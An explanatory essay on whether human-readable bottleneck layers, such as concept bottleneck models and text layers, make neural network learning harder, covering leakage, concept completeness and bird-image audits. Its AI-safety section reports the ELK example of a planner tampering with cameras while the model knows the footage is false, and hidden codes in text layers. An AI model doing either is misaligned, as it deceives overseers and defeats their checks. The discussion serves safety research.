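# Do explanation bottlenecks inside a neural network make learning harder?

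## What an explanation bottleneck is, and three ways it can make learning harder

An explanation bottleneck is a human-readable layer inside a neural network through which all information must pass on its way to the output. The layer may hold a list of named concepts, such as the wing colour and beak shape of a bird in a photograph, or a passage of written text. Researchers build these layers so that a person can see what an answer is based on, but they disagree about how the layers affect learning. Some think that restricting a network's intermediate results to human vocabulary limits what the network can learn or slows it down. Others think that good human descriptions give the network useful intermediate steps and speed up its learning. Each view may be right for different tasks, and part of the disagreement comes from people using "harder to learn" to mean different things.

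A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear operation and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. In an ordinary network, nobody assigns them a meaning. *The Story So Far*, a glossary of interpretability methods, gives the toy example of an AI with three neurons whose activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the subject is cats. A person who saw only those three numbers could not tell that the subject was cats.

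Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly calculating which small change to each weight would reduce it and moving all the weights a little in that direction. The stochastic version estimates the direction from one randomly chosen example at a time, which makes each step noisier but much faster to compute. In end-to-end training, the loss depends only on the network's final answer and doesn't specify the steps in between.

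### The bottleneck and its neighbours

Write *x* for the input, *c* for the contents of the readable layer and *y* for the answer. A bottleneck splits the network into two functions:

x → c = g(x) → y = f(c)

The second function, *f*, receives only *c*. So if *g* gives two photographs the same description, *f* must give them the same answer, even if the photographs are very different. Nearly all concerns about bottlenecks follow from this property. The most familiar design is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions alone.

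With a side explanation, the network computes hidden activations *h* and uses them to produce both an answer and an explanation. Deleting the explanation does not change the answer. Training on the explanation may still change *h*, for better or worse, but the information needed for the answer never has to pass through the explanation.

Researchers produce other explanations after training, so these cannot slow the learning down. For example, a researcher can average a network's activations over many inputs about cats and treat the result as a "cat" direction, which is the idea behind the linear probe in *The Story So Far*. Olah (2021), in *Interpretability*, called for a far more ambitious method: reverse engineering trained networks into algorithms that people can understand.

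Some networks with a readable layer also have a bypass channel, which carries information around that layer. The answer becomes y = f(c, r), where *r* might be a set of unlabelled concepts or a residual term that adds hidden activations back in. If *r* is wide enough, *f* can compute *y* without using *c*, so good accuracy from such a network is weak evidence that bottlenecks do little harm.

A layer with no bypass can still carry more information than its labels convey to a person. If the concept "brown wing" can take any value between 0 and 1, training can use the difference between 0.81 and 0.83 to encode information about the beak. Researchers call this leakage. Leakage loosens the constraint, so a network may avoid some of the added difficulty in learning by being less readable than its labels suggest.

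### Three sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, start from the gap between a trained model's expected loss on new data and the lowest loss that any function could reach. Let F be the family of functions that training may choose from. Let h\* be the best function of all, h_F the best one inside F, h_n the member of F that fits the *n* training examples best, and h̃_n the function that training hands back when it stops. With E for expected loss, and averaging over the possible training sets, the gap splits like this:

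E(h̃_n) − E(h\*) = [E(h_F) − E(h\*)] + [E(h_n) − E(h_F)] + [E(h̃_n) − E(h_n)]

The first bracket is approximation error, which arises because the family does not contain the ideal function. The second is estimation error, which arises because *n* examples are a finite and somewhat misleading sample. The last is optimisation error, which arises because training stops before it has found the best fit. A larger family usually lowers approximation error and raises estimation error.

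A made-up example of a pump shows how a bottleneck changes each term. The pump has ten on–off sensors, and all 1,024 combinations are equally likely. An alarm should sound when the pump is both hot and shaking, but the right answer reverses when five specific other sensors are all on, which happens in one case out of 32.

One learner keeps a full table with an entry for each of the 1,024 combinations, and tosses a coin for any combination it has not yet seen. The other has a bottleneck. It may pass on only the two concepts "hot" and "shaking", each of which it reads straight off a sensor, so its table has four entries. Their expected error rates are easy to work out:

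| Training examples | Two-concept bottleneck | Full table |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 19% |
| 3,000 | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 3.1% | under 0.01% |

The bottleneck has an approximation error of 3.1% that more data cannot remove, because the exception depends on sensors that are not inputs to *f*. But its estimation error falls to nearly zero after very few examples. The full table has no approximation error, but its estimation error is very large until the training data covers most of the combinations. The two error lines cross at roughly 2,800 examples, after which the full table has the lower error.

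Optimisation error has played no part so far, because filling in a table takes one pass. It appears when both tables are replaced with networks trained by gradient descent, and the same bottleneck can increase or decrease it without changing the set of allowed functions. If someone supplies the correct values of "hot" and "shaking" during training, learning *g* and *f* becomes two small problems, each with a direct error signal, and training should get easier. If those labels are removed but the layer must still output a strict yes or no, a tiny change to a weight almost never flips a yes into a no. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights in *g* is then zero nearly everywhere, so plain gradient descent has no direction to follow.

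How much that route matters depends on whether examples or computing time runs out first. Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale when the supply of examples is the limit. Training can then continue until the optimisation error is negligible, so the result depends on the tradeoff between approximation and estimation error. In a large-scale problem, computing time is the limit, and stopping early can be the right choice because it leaves time to process more examples. In their analysis, stochastic gradient descent is one of the worst methods for minimising training loss but among the best for reaching a low error on new data in a fixed time.

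They also give a way to measure "slower" by the number of training steps. Stochastic gradient descent needs a number of steps of order νκ²/ρ to bring the training loss within ρ of its minimum, where ν reflects the noise in the gradients and κ is the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the loss around that minimum. A bottleneck would therefore quadruple the number of steps if it doubled κ, or cut it to a quarter if it halved κ. The proof assumes a loss with a single minimum and functions that are linear in their weights. Deep networks satisfy neither assumption, so the formula helps explain how a bottleneck could affect training speed but doesn't reliably predict the number of steps. It still shows why counting the functions that a constraint excludes isn't enough to determine how fast training will go.

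### What to measure

Experimenters measure how much harder a bottleneck makes learning in several ways. They can give the constrained and unconstrained models the same compute and compare their final losses. They can fix a target loss and count the training steps or examples each model needs to reach it. Or they can calculate how many times as much compute the constrained model needs to match the unconstrained one, such as twice as much.

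These measures can disagree about the same pair of models. In the pump example, the bottleneck model needs about 20 examples to reach 5% error and the full-table model needs about 2,400, so the bottleneck model looks more than a hundred times more efficient. The full-table model reaches 1% error with about 4,000 examples, but the bottleneck model never does, so no multiplier can describe the difference at that target.

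I think whether a finite multiplier exists depends on whether the learner has a floor like the 3.1% in the pump example. A slow learner eventually catches up unless it has such a floor.

The distinction is less clear when the readable layer can itself grow, since a longer list of concepts or a longer text may lower the floor. Human labels also complicate comparisons of compute, because a concept bottleneck model that reaches its target in fewer steps may do so thanks to thousands of hours of annotation that the comparison leaves out.

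### Readability as a smaller set of models

Researchers don't agree on what "interpretable" means, so *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) leaves the word undefined and models the requirement that a classifier be interpretable. Let H be the set of classifiers a learner could choose from, and let H_I be the subset that some judge accepts as interpretable. The judge may consider the task and the audience but not the training data. The learner then picks the classifier with the fewest training errors, from H_I if interpretability is required and from H otherwise.

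Whatever the judge prefers, the best classifier in H_I can never beat the best one in H, because H contains both. (Dziugaite and colleagues use "approximation error" for the error of the best classifier in the set, while Bottou and Bousquet use it for the gap to the ideal function. The difference cancels when comparing two sets on the same task.) Estimation error, however, tends to be smaller for H_I. Its upper bound shrinks with the number of examples *m* and grows with the set's VC dimension *d*, roughly as √(d/m). The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. In the pump example, *d* is 1,024 for the full table and 4 for the bottleneck, so the bound for the full table is about sixteen times as large.

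With far more data than the VC dimension of H, estimation error is small for both sets, so there is a noticeable trade-off only if H_I lacks a good classifier. With moderate data, using H_I may reduce estimation error by as much as it increases approximation error, or by more, in which case the readable model is more accurate. However, when the best classifier in H makes almost no errors, the error bound for H can shrink like d/m, much faster than √(d/m). If the best classifier in H_I does make errors, the bound for H_I still shrinks at the slower rate, and the smaller set's apparent advantage can disappear.

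According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when no interpretable model exists within the set of accurate models. Published results go both ways, as this condition would suggest. Dziugaite and colleagues cite healthcare work by Caruana and colleagues that treats a trade-off as unavoidable, but also examples from Cynthia Rudin in which the interpretable choice improved performance. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, beat the main transparent model by less than 5% in accuracy on average. That difference is modest, but it comes from swapping one kind of model for another, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a readable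 layer in the middle of a deep network.

Dziugaite and colleagues also work through a case where the only added difficulty is computational. The rules to be learned cover *n* yes–no variables and consist of three "and" clauses joined by "or", such as "(hot and shaking) or (loud and not cooled) or (old and leaking)". A person can read such a rule, but no algorithm that must give its answer in that form can reliably learn one in a reasonable time (time polynomial in *n*) unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Learning is easier if the answer can take another form. Any such rule can be multiplied out, like brackets in algebra, into one long "and" of small clauses, each of which joins three conditions with "or". There are at most (2n)³ of these small clauses, and learning which ones belong is easy. The long version needs on the order of *n*³ examples, where the short one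 needs on the order of *n*, and for a hundred variables it draws on a pool of eight million possible clauses, so it isn't readable. But it computes exactly the same function, so the approximation error is the same.

This is probably the clearest argument that readability can make learning harder even when a readable solution exists. It assumes that both learners see the same inputs and final labels, and that the readable learner differs only in having fewer options. The opposing camp rejects this assumption. A teacher who also supplies the right intermediate values adds information, which a theory of restricted sets does not account for.

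### Why AI safety researchers care

People who work on AI safety have a more pressing reason than diagnostics to want readable layers. Christiano's post *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* describes the fear that a powerful AI will deliberately do something destructive that no one wanted, and suggests that a reasonably complete account of the network's reasoning would help rule this out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a concrete example. A model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner picks the actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may well represent that the footage is false, even though nothing it outputs reveals this.

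The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which released their report, offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for proposals on how to get such a model to report what it knows. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's contest text, assumes that gradient descent can build understanding that a human-comprehensible process of inquiry can't build with similar computing resources. If so, a network confined to human concepts will perform worse than an unconfined one with equal compute. ARC expects that people could eventually grasp the missing facts with more time or more help from AI, so the claim is about what can be learned with fixed resources and does not imply a permanent limit.

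Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, raised this point in the contest discussion. He asked for a strategy that ARC believed would work and that failed only because it required too many resources. The resources required could be very large and could grow with the system's capability, as long as they did not limit how capable the system could ultimately become. *All of Jared Kaplan's Comments + Replies*, the forum's list of his posts, includes Paul Christiano's reply that one could train a model to predict human predictions instead of reality, but that beyond this he knew of no easy way to make the problem "merely" one of needing many resources.

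In another comment, probably from late 2021 or early 2022, Kaplan proposed replacing some of an AI's activations with natural language, so that certain layers could communicate with the next only in words. People would check that the words were relevant and concise, and AIs would be trained to do the same checking at scale. He also suggested testing whether changing the input to a part of the system changes its output in a sensible way, and having weaker models paraphrase the text between layers to remove hidden codes. His slogan for the approach was "enforce interpretability at any cost", and he expected a big loss of capability, maybe an enormous one. He thought it plausible that the loss would be much smaller for extremely capable systems than for the models of the day, but that conjecture needs separate evidence.

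Kaplan saw that much depends on how powerful the parts between the text layers are. In the most cautious design, every part is at or below human level. In the riskiest, a single layer of text cuts one huge system in half, and each half remains as opaque as before. He also worried that a system might be so large that it behaves badly as a whole even though every step makes sense.

The reply, most likely by Christiano, distinguished two approaches by what the training rewards. One can optimise the text-using parts to carry out a good process, and hope that good outcomes follow because the process is good. The reply described this as safe but significantly limited in capability. One can instead optimise the text itself for good outcomes, which the reply called pretty dangerous by default. Each step may read sensibly while nobody understands why the steps lead to good results, since the information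 in the text need not be working in the way a reader expects. The reply argued for starting with a process people understand and carefully adding opaque pieces, rather than starting with an opaque system and adding controls such as paraphrasing.

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* explains that the cautious option requires someone to break a long task into short ones that are meaningful on their own, so that people can demonstrate and judge each one. This severely restricts the set of allowed models, and it also gives each short task its own training signal. Optimising for outcomes relaxes the restriction, because gradient descent can then use the text in any way that lowers the loss. So if a text layer barely makes learning harder, the task may suit human language, or training may have found a use for the words that their readers don't know about.

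## What a fixed list of concepts leaves out

Both possibilities are easiest to measure in concept bottleneck models, because people fix the list of concepts before training begins. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turned ordinary image networks into such models by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that pushes each unit towards the label a person gave for that concept. Earlier concept models had been less accurate than end-to-end networks, which left the impression that readable concepts must reduce accuracy.

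### Training the two halves

With *g* and *f* as before (image to concepts, concepts to answer), the loss is

L = L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_c(g(x), c)

L_y measures the error in the answer, L_c adds up the errors in the concepts, and λ sets how much the concept errors count.

Independent training fits *g* to predict concepts from images and, separately, fits *f* to predict answers from the correct concept labels. At test time *f* receives *g*'s predictions instead, which contain kinds of mistakes that were absent from its training data. Sequential training fits *g* first and then fits *f* to *g*'s predictions, so *f* can learn to put less weight on a concept that *g* often gets wrong. Joint training minimises the whole loss at once, so the error in the answer also adjusts *g*, and *g*'s predictions for a concept may change if that helps *f*. Joint training becomes end-to-end training as λ shrinks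 towards zero and approaches sequential training as λ grows very large.

Koh and colleagues compared these schemes on two tasks. The first uses 36,369 knee X-rays. The model predicts ten features that radiologists grade in each image, such as bone spurs, and uses them to predict how severe the arthritis is on a scale from 0 to 3. The second uses CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The model predicts 112 yes–no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and uses them to predict the species.

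| Model | Knee X-rays: typical error in grade (RMSE) | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard end-to-end network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck lowered the error slightly. On the bird task, the independent and sequential models made over a third more mistakes than the standard network. Joint training removed most of that difference, but it gave the concept loss only a hundredth of the weight of the species loss (λ = 0.01). The lowest bird error, 16.2%, came from a network that learned the attributes as a side task and did not have to use them to predict the species.

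The two tasks also differed in how much data the models needed. On the knee task, the sequential model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the data. On the bird task, the independent and sequential models did worse than the standard network at every data size, and the joint model had only a slight advantage when photographs were scarce.

The knee task suits a bottleneck unusually well, because radiologists use those ten features to assign the severity grade in the first place. Koh and colleagues also analysed a simplified case in which every relationship is linear and the answer depends on the input only through the concepts. Let *d* be the number of input values, *k* the number of concepts, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the variance of the noise in the concepts and in the answers. As the training set grows, the ratio between the two models' excess errors obeys

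(excess error of independent bottleneck) / (excess error of standard model) ≤ ((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 1,000 input values, ten concepts, an answer noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1, the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the answers, the bound rises to about a half. So a short list of low-noise concepts can greatly reduce the data needed. But the formula assumes that the list is complete, so it covers only estimation error.

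### What no later layer can recover

Information theory puts a number on the cost of an incomplete list. If 200 species are equally common, naming the right one takes log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits, where one bit is the answer to a fair yes–no question. Suppose the concepts supply 5.64 of those bits on average and leave 2 unresolved. Fano's inequality, a standard result, links the unresolved part H(Y|C) to the error rate *e* of any predictor that sees only the concepts:

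H(Y|C) ≤ h(e) + e·log₂(K − 1)

Here *K* is the number of classes, and h(e) is the uncertainty about whether the predictor is wrong, which never exceeds 1 bit. Rounding h(e) up to 1 and K − 1 up to K gives a simpler version:

e ≥ (H(Y|C) − 1) / log₂ K = (2 − 1) / 7.64 ≈ 13%

Solving the original inequality without rounding raises the minimum to about 17%. A bigger *f*, more photographs or longer training cannot reduce the error below that, so it is approximation error, like the 3.1% floor in the pump example.

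The actual error can be much higher than the minimum. If the 200 species fall into 50 groups of four and each group shares a description, 2 bits of uncertainty remain and the best guess is wrong 75% of the time. If the concepts identify the species in 74% of photographs and give no information in the rest, about 2 bits also remain, but the best guess is wrong 26% of the time.

A list's contents matter much more than its length. Eight yes–no answers can distinguish 256 species, and 112 allow about 5 × 10³³ combinations. But a list that doesn't mention legs cannot separate two species that differ only in leg colour. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) gives the example of an animal list without "scales", which a model needs to recognise reptiles. He argues that incomplete lists are the normal case, because annotation is expensive and nobody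 can foresee every concept a future task will need. Software can now compile the lists automatically, but he points out that the resulting models still tend to perform worse than opaque networks in their developers' own evaluations.

A missing concept can also make the listed ones confusing. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and tracks two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects that getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. But diving into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both at once, which makes no sense without the concept of depth. They propose finding such gaps by comparing the listed concepts with features that a second network extracts without labels.

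Leaving out misleading information can also help. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background during training and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network's error rate in identifying species was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. Many species share an attribute such as "black wing", so it appears against many backgrounds during training and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

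### Is the bird list complete?

The answer depends on which labels one uses. Crowdworkers recorded which attributes they could see in each CUB photograph. Because these records are noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows show black wings, every crow photograph gets the label "black wings", even those where the wings are hidden.

After the vote, each species has a unique code of 112 answers, so the list is complete in principle and Fano's minimum is zero. The extra mistakes of the independent and sequential models must therefore arise when *g* predicts the attributes from a photograph or when *f* uses imperfect predictions, not from facts that these labels omit.

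But a code shared by every photograph of a species doesn't describe what a particular photograph shows. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted labels with the original records and found that the two agree for only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. They then trained classifiers without photographs, using only what a person had noted about each bird in the original records. The best one named the right species 37.5% of the time.

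That figure isn't a strict ceiling, because a single crowdworker labelled each image, sometimes wrongly, and yes–no labels omit differences of degree that a network could detect. Still, common concept models exceed 70% on the same birds. A network can reach near-perfect accuracy on the voted attributes by first recognising the species and then, in effect, looking up that species' attributes. It would then be deriving the attributes from the species, the reverse of what the design intends.

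### How information gets past the labels

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) shows why joint training encourages leakage. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, but the concept predictor *g* can learn to give fur a slightly higher probability than a tail for cats, and the reverse for dogs. This makes the concept predictions slightly worse but the answers much better, so the total loss goes down.

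Leakage can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no" and accuracy should have been 50%. They trained *g* first, without any information about the odd–even task, then trained *f* on its probabilities, and accuracy reached 69%. A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability of being a 4 than one that looks nothing like it, so the probabilities carry information about the digit's shape.

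Another of their experiments shows that leakage can almost completely hide a missing concept. Three independent numbers are each positive or negative, and the task is to predict whether at least two are positive. The concept list covers only the signs of the first two numbers, so the third matters only when those signs differ. A predictor given only the two signs can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A network trained on the true signs reached that limit, but the jointly trained concept model got 0.999. Its two concept units also carried information about the third number, and each could predict that number's sign with an AUC of about 0.75.

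Such results led Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) to argue, in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, that the usual loss doesn't impose a bottleneck at all. It requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't stop the unit from containing more, so in the worst case one unit could encode the whole image. In one test, the network had to name an object's shape, and the concept list left out the object's horizontal position, which also mattered for the answer. The concept layer still removed 28% of the uncertainty about that position, beyond what the listed concepts explain, compared with 35% for the matching layer of an unconstrained network. Fano's inequality holds in both cases, but it applies to all the information in the layer, and leakage lowers the minimum error by adding to that information.

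The weight λ strongly affects how much leaks. When Havasi and colleagues trained a joint bird model with λ = 1, its species accuracy was 75.4%, and it got all 112 attributes right for 47.7% of photographs. With λ = 0.01, species accuracy rose to 82.1%, but the model got every attribute right for only 0.1% of photographs. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), an early study of leakage that used λ = 0.01 for the birds, acknowledges that its results depend heavily on this choice.

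Leakage can also happen when *g* uses the wrong part of the picture, even if there is no hidden code in the decimals. Saralajew and colleagues built a model that scores each attribute from a single small patch of the photograph, and measured how well a simple classifier could name the species from the scores. The classifier was right 72% of the time when the scores came from a network that uses the whole image, 43% with patches 33 pixels wide, and 16% with patches 9 pixels wide.

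Some of this drop occurred because very small patches can't show a shape or a pattern, and accuracy on the attributes fell too. But at 33 pixels the model still got 90% of the attributes right, and its species accuracy was close to the 37% achievable from the human records. Adding joint training to this model raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% and cut attribute accuracy from 90% to 71%. Saralajew and colleagues caution that changing the network may alter more than its field of view, so the percentages don't show exactly how much accuracy comes from each source.

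Using small patches does not guarantee that a model predicts each attribute from the relevant part of the image either. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the patch model on the voted labels, its scores for body attributes peaked near the body in only 18% of cases, and it often predicted body, wing and tail attributes from the bird's head. The head is the best clue to the species, and the species determines all the voted labels. With the original per-image labels, the scores for body attributes peaked near the body in 46% of cases.

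### Closing the leak

The obvious remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it to *f*. Researchers call the rounded values hard concepts and the original probabilities soft concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested hard concepts on artificial data whose concepts are unrelated to the answer. Soft concepts still gave high accuracy, and rounding them reduced it to about 50%, as it should.

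On the birds, Havasi and colleagues found a much smaller loss of accuracy. Their hard model identified the species correctly 79.5% of the time, against 82.7% for the best soft model. They traced the difference to *g* predicting each concept separately. Such a model can't represent that fur and scales exclude each other, so it gives some probability to animals with both. When *g* predicted the concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions to make each new one, accuracy rose to 81.7%. On a second task, predicting a warning score from hospital records, this version reached 48.5%, slightly better than every soft model.

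Both of these concept lists are complete in the sense that the labels determine the answer, and on the birds they do so through the species codes. The results therefore don't establish that a strict bottleneck does almost no harm in general. The improved hard model got all 112 attributes right for 81.4% of photographs and the species right for 81.7%. Figures this close are to be expected if the model identifies the species first and then outputs its code.

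Researchers also disagree about whether hard concepts rule out leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) says that they do by definition, because *g* learns without regard to the task and outputs only yes or no. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes–no concepts, each made by dividing the input space at random, can capture a good deal of information about the data. In the bird audit by Saralajew and colleagues, rounding the scores of an ordinary concept model trained on the voted labels lowered a simple classifier's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Rounding removes the information in the decimals but doesn't change a "yes" that the network inferred from the species.

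Almudévar and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, penalizing any information a unit carries beyond its concept. The penalty pulls the unit's value towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and random noise masks small deviations. They tested the penalty with deliberately incomplete concept lists. The bird list, for instance, kept 12 of 27 attribute groups.

| Task | Unconstrained network | Ordinary concept bottleneck | Bottleneck with strongest penalty |
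|---|---|---|---|
| Object shape (MPI3D) | 100.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Object shape (Shapes3D) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Everyday images (CIFAR-10) | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 77.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animal classes (AwA2) | 91.6% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence of a limit on what a fixed list can express. Two other methods, which pass on only yes–no concepts, scored 24.2% on MPI3D and 29.7% on Shapes3D. A training difficulty would probably affect the methods to different degrees, so their close agreement suggests that they have all reached the same limit. It also means that nearly all of the ordinary bottleneck's advantage on these tasks came from leakage.

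The last three rows are less reassuring than they look because the penalty did not eliminate leakage there. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary bottleneck removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about the omitted attributes, and the strictest version still removed 17.6%. The small loss of accuracy on that task is therefore weak evidence that incomplete lists do little harm to accuracy. The birds are a better test because leakage fell from 3.8% to 2.4%. Accuracy on that task fell by about four percentage points, though the strictest version's accuracy varied by 1.5 points between runs.

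### Letting more through on purpose

Espinosa Zarlenga draws a different lesson from the same literature. He argues that if concept lists are nearly always incomplete, an accurate model needs some leakage, and that this leakage can be benign. He considers a model healthy if its answers improve when a person corrects its concepts. He recommends training the model to answer well even when every listed concept is set to its true value, so that *f* learns to combine corrections with whatever other information the layer carries.

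This is a reasonable defence of leaky models as tools. But it also implies that the listed concepts alone would hold the network back, because otherwise leakage wouldn't be necessary. And it does little to reassure the safety researchers, who want to rule out hidden reasoning, because a model that responds well to corrections can still rely on information that nobody can read.

Concept embeddings, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, explicitly widen the layer by giving each concept a vector of numbers. The model computes a readable score from the vector, but *f* takes the vector itself as input. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, concept embeddings raised bird accuracy from 72.6% to 76.9% with the voted labels, and from 58.2% to 67.5% with the per-image labels.

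The gains came mostly from the vectors, which people don't see. A classifier given only the readable scores reached 69.7% and 52.2%, while one given the vectors came close to the model's full accuracy. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept refers to, the model's answer changed in 19.4% of cases. But the readable score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random patch.

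Almudévar and colleagues found no such gain when they trained both kinds of model themselves. Concept embeddings scored 77.5% on the birds, against 77.6% for an ordinary concept bottleneck. On the object-shape task where position was missing from the list, the embeddings removed 43% of the uncertainty about position, more than the unconstrained network did. An ordinary bottleneck that already leaks enough information gains little from the extra capacity of embeddings.

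Havasi and colleagues preferred a separate bypass channel of extra, unlabeled yes–no concepts. With it, hard models trained on partial lists were as accurate as leaky ones. A user can switch the channel off to measure how well the model does with the named concepts alone, and so estimate how complete the list is. Mahinpei and colleagues had earlier tried a similar idea with less success. Their extra unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and the named units still leaked. However, all their units were soft, so the model did not need the extra one.

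Some recent models avoid the constraint by accident. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call this the linearity problem in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. Suppose a large pretrained network turns an image into a vector *x*, a matrix *B* turns *x* into concept scores, and a matrix *A* turns the scores into an answer. Since A(Bx) = (AB)x, the two matrices act as a single linear classifier. If there are as many independent concepts as there are numbers in *x*, a suitable *A* can reproduce any linear classifier, so a list of random words would work as well as carefully chosen concepts.

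CBM-Suite, Tapli and colleagues' toolkit, inserts a nonlinear layer between the concept scores and the classifier so that accuracy depends on which concepts are on the list. It also uses an entropy-based measure to assess, before any training, how well a list suits a dataset. To recover accuracy, *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* uses distillation, in which the bottleneck model learns to imitate the outputs of a linear classifier that sees *x* directly. Imitating that classifier cannot get a missing fact through the concept layer. If distillation narrows the accuracy gap, either part of the gap was due to poor training or distillation has encouraged leakage through the scores, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

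### Slower training

There is less evidence that a concept layer slows training than that it limits the final result. The best figures come from Havasi and colleagues' training schedules for the birds, where the labels contain everything needed to determine the answer. They trained the soft models for 60 passes through the data, the hard model for 150, and the version that predicts concepts in sequence for 200. Multiplying by the time per pass gives training times of about 53 minutes, a little over two hours, and about four and a half hours.

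The researchers chose these schedules, and the timings are approximate, so the ratios are rough. The pattern also depends on the task. On the hospital records, all three types took 20 passes, and the hard model's passes were only about a tenth longer than the soft models'. Predicting concepts in sequence, however, made each pass seven times as long.

A hard layer with labels avoids the zero-slope problem from the pump example, because each half of the model has its own loss. The unlabelled channel has no loss of its own, so Havasi and colleagues had to train it by estimating the gradient from random settings of the extra concepts. They say this method works well when there are few extra concepts.

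Koh and colleagues reported another sign of trouble with optimisation. Their joint bird model normally passed raw concept scores to *f*. Its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4% when they first squashed the scores into probabilities between 0 and 1, and they suspected that the squashing made training harder. Squashing is reversible, so lost information can't explain the increase. But *f* was a single linear layer, which cannot undo the squashing, so the set of functions the model could express had also changed.

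The two effects are often impossible to separate in applied work. In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) graded pain in 484 photographs of sheep using eight facial states from a veterinary scale, such as "ear rotated" and "eye partly closed". They measured agreement with the correct grades by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The concept bottleneck scored 0.524 ± 0.077 and a plain network without explanations scored 0.609 ± 0.046 (mean ± standard deviation over five splits of the data). The gap is about one standard deviation, and they do not claim it is significant.

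The two models also differ in more than the bottleneck. Unlike the plain network, the concept model mixes information between regions of the face. Removing this mixing lowered its kappa to 0.446, which nearly doubles the gap. But a version of the plain network that takes the strongest signal from any region, as the concept model does, scored only 0.572. Depending on the comparison, the bottleneck could lower kappa by anywhere from 0.05 to 0.16. Every model trained for at most 150 passes through the same few hundred images, so the study can't show whether more sheep or more training would close the gap.

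In a more informative test, they kept the eight-number layer but stopped training it on the facial states. Accuracy on the states fell from 80% to 11%, while kappa stayed at 0.528. So if the bottleneck did hurt performance here, the harm came from reducing the face to eight numbers, because training those numbers to match the named states had no measurable effect on kappa.

The sheep example also shows why it is hard to repair an incomplete list by adding concepts. The most severe nose state, a muzzle drawn into a long V, occurs once among 1,941 labelled regions. Yet in a sample of twelve test images, the model predicted it for six of eleven noses, all of them relaxed, and used it as evidence that the animal was free of pain. Adding a concept can lower the minimum possible error, but the network has to learn the concept from examples, and the concepts most likely to be missing from a list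 are often rare. Using written text is one way to avoid fixing the list in advance, because text can mention a fact only when it matters.

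## Training through a layer of written text

A layer of written text can hold far more information than a fixed list of concepts. Twenty words from a vocabulary of 30,000 can form about 10⁸⁹ sequences. Training is the more immediate difficulty, because choosing a word is a discrete step, which leaves gradient descent without a useful gradient.

### Why the gradient stops at a word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and uses that token as input for the next step. In a network with a text bottleneck, the later layers receive only the tokens that the earlier layers picked.

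Backpropagation computes gradients by working backwards from the loss and multiplying the slopes of the operations along the way. If the model always writes the most likely word, that choice has a slope of zero nearly everywhere, like the strict yes-or-no layer in the pump example, so the product is zero and the weights before the text get no training signal. Picking words at random in proportion to their probabilities doesn't restore the signal, because each draw still produces one whole word or another.

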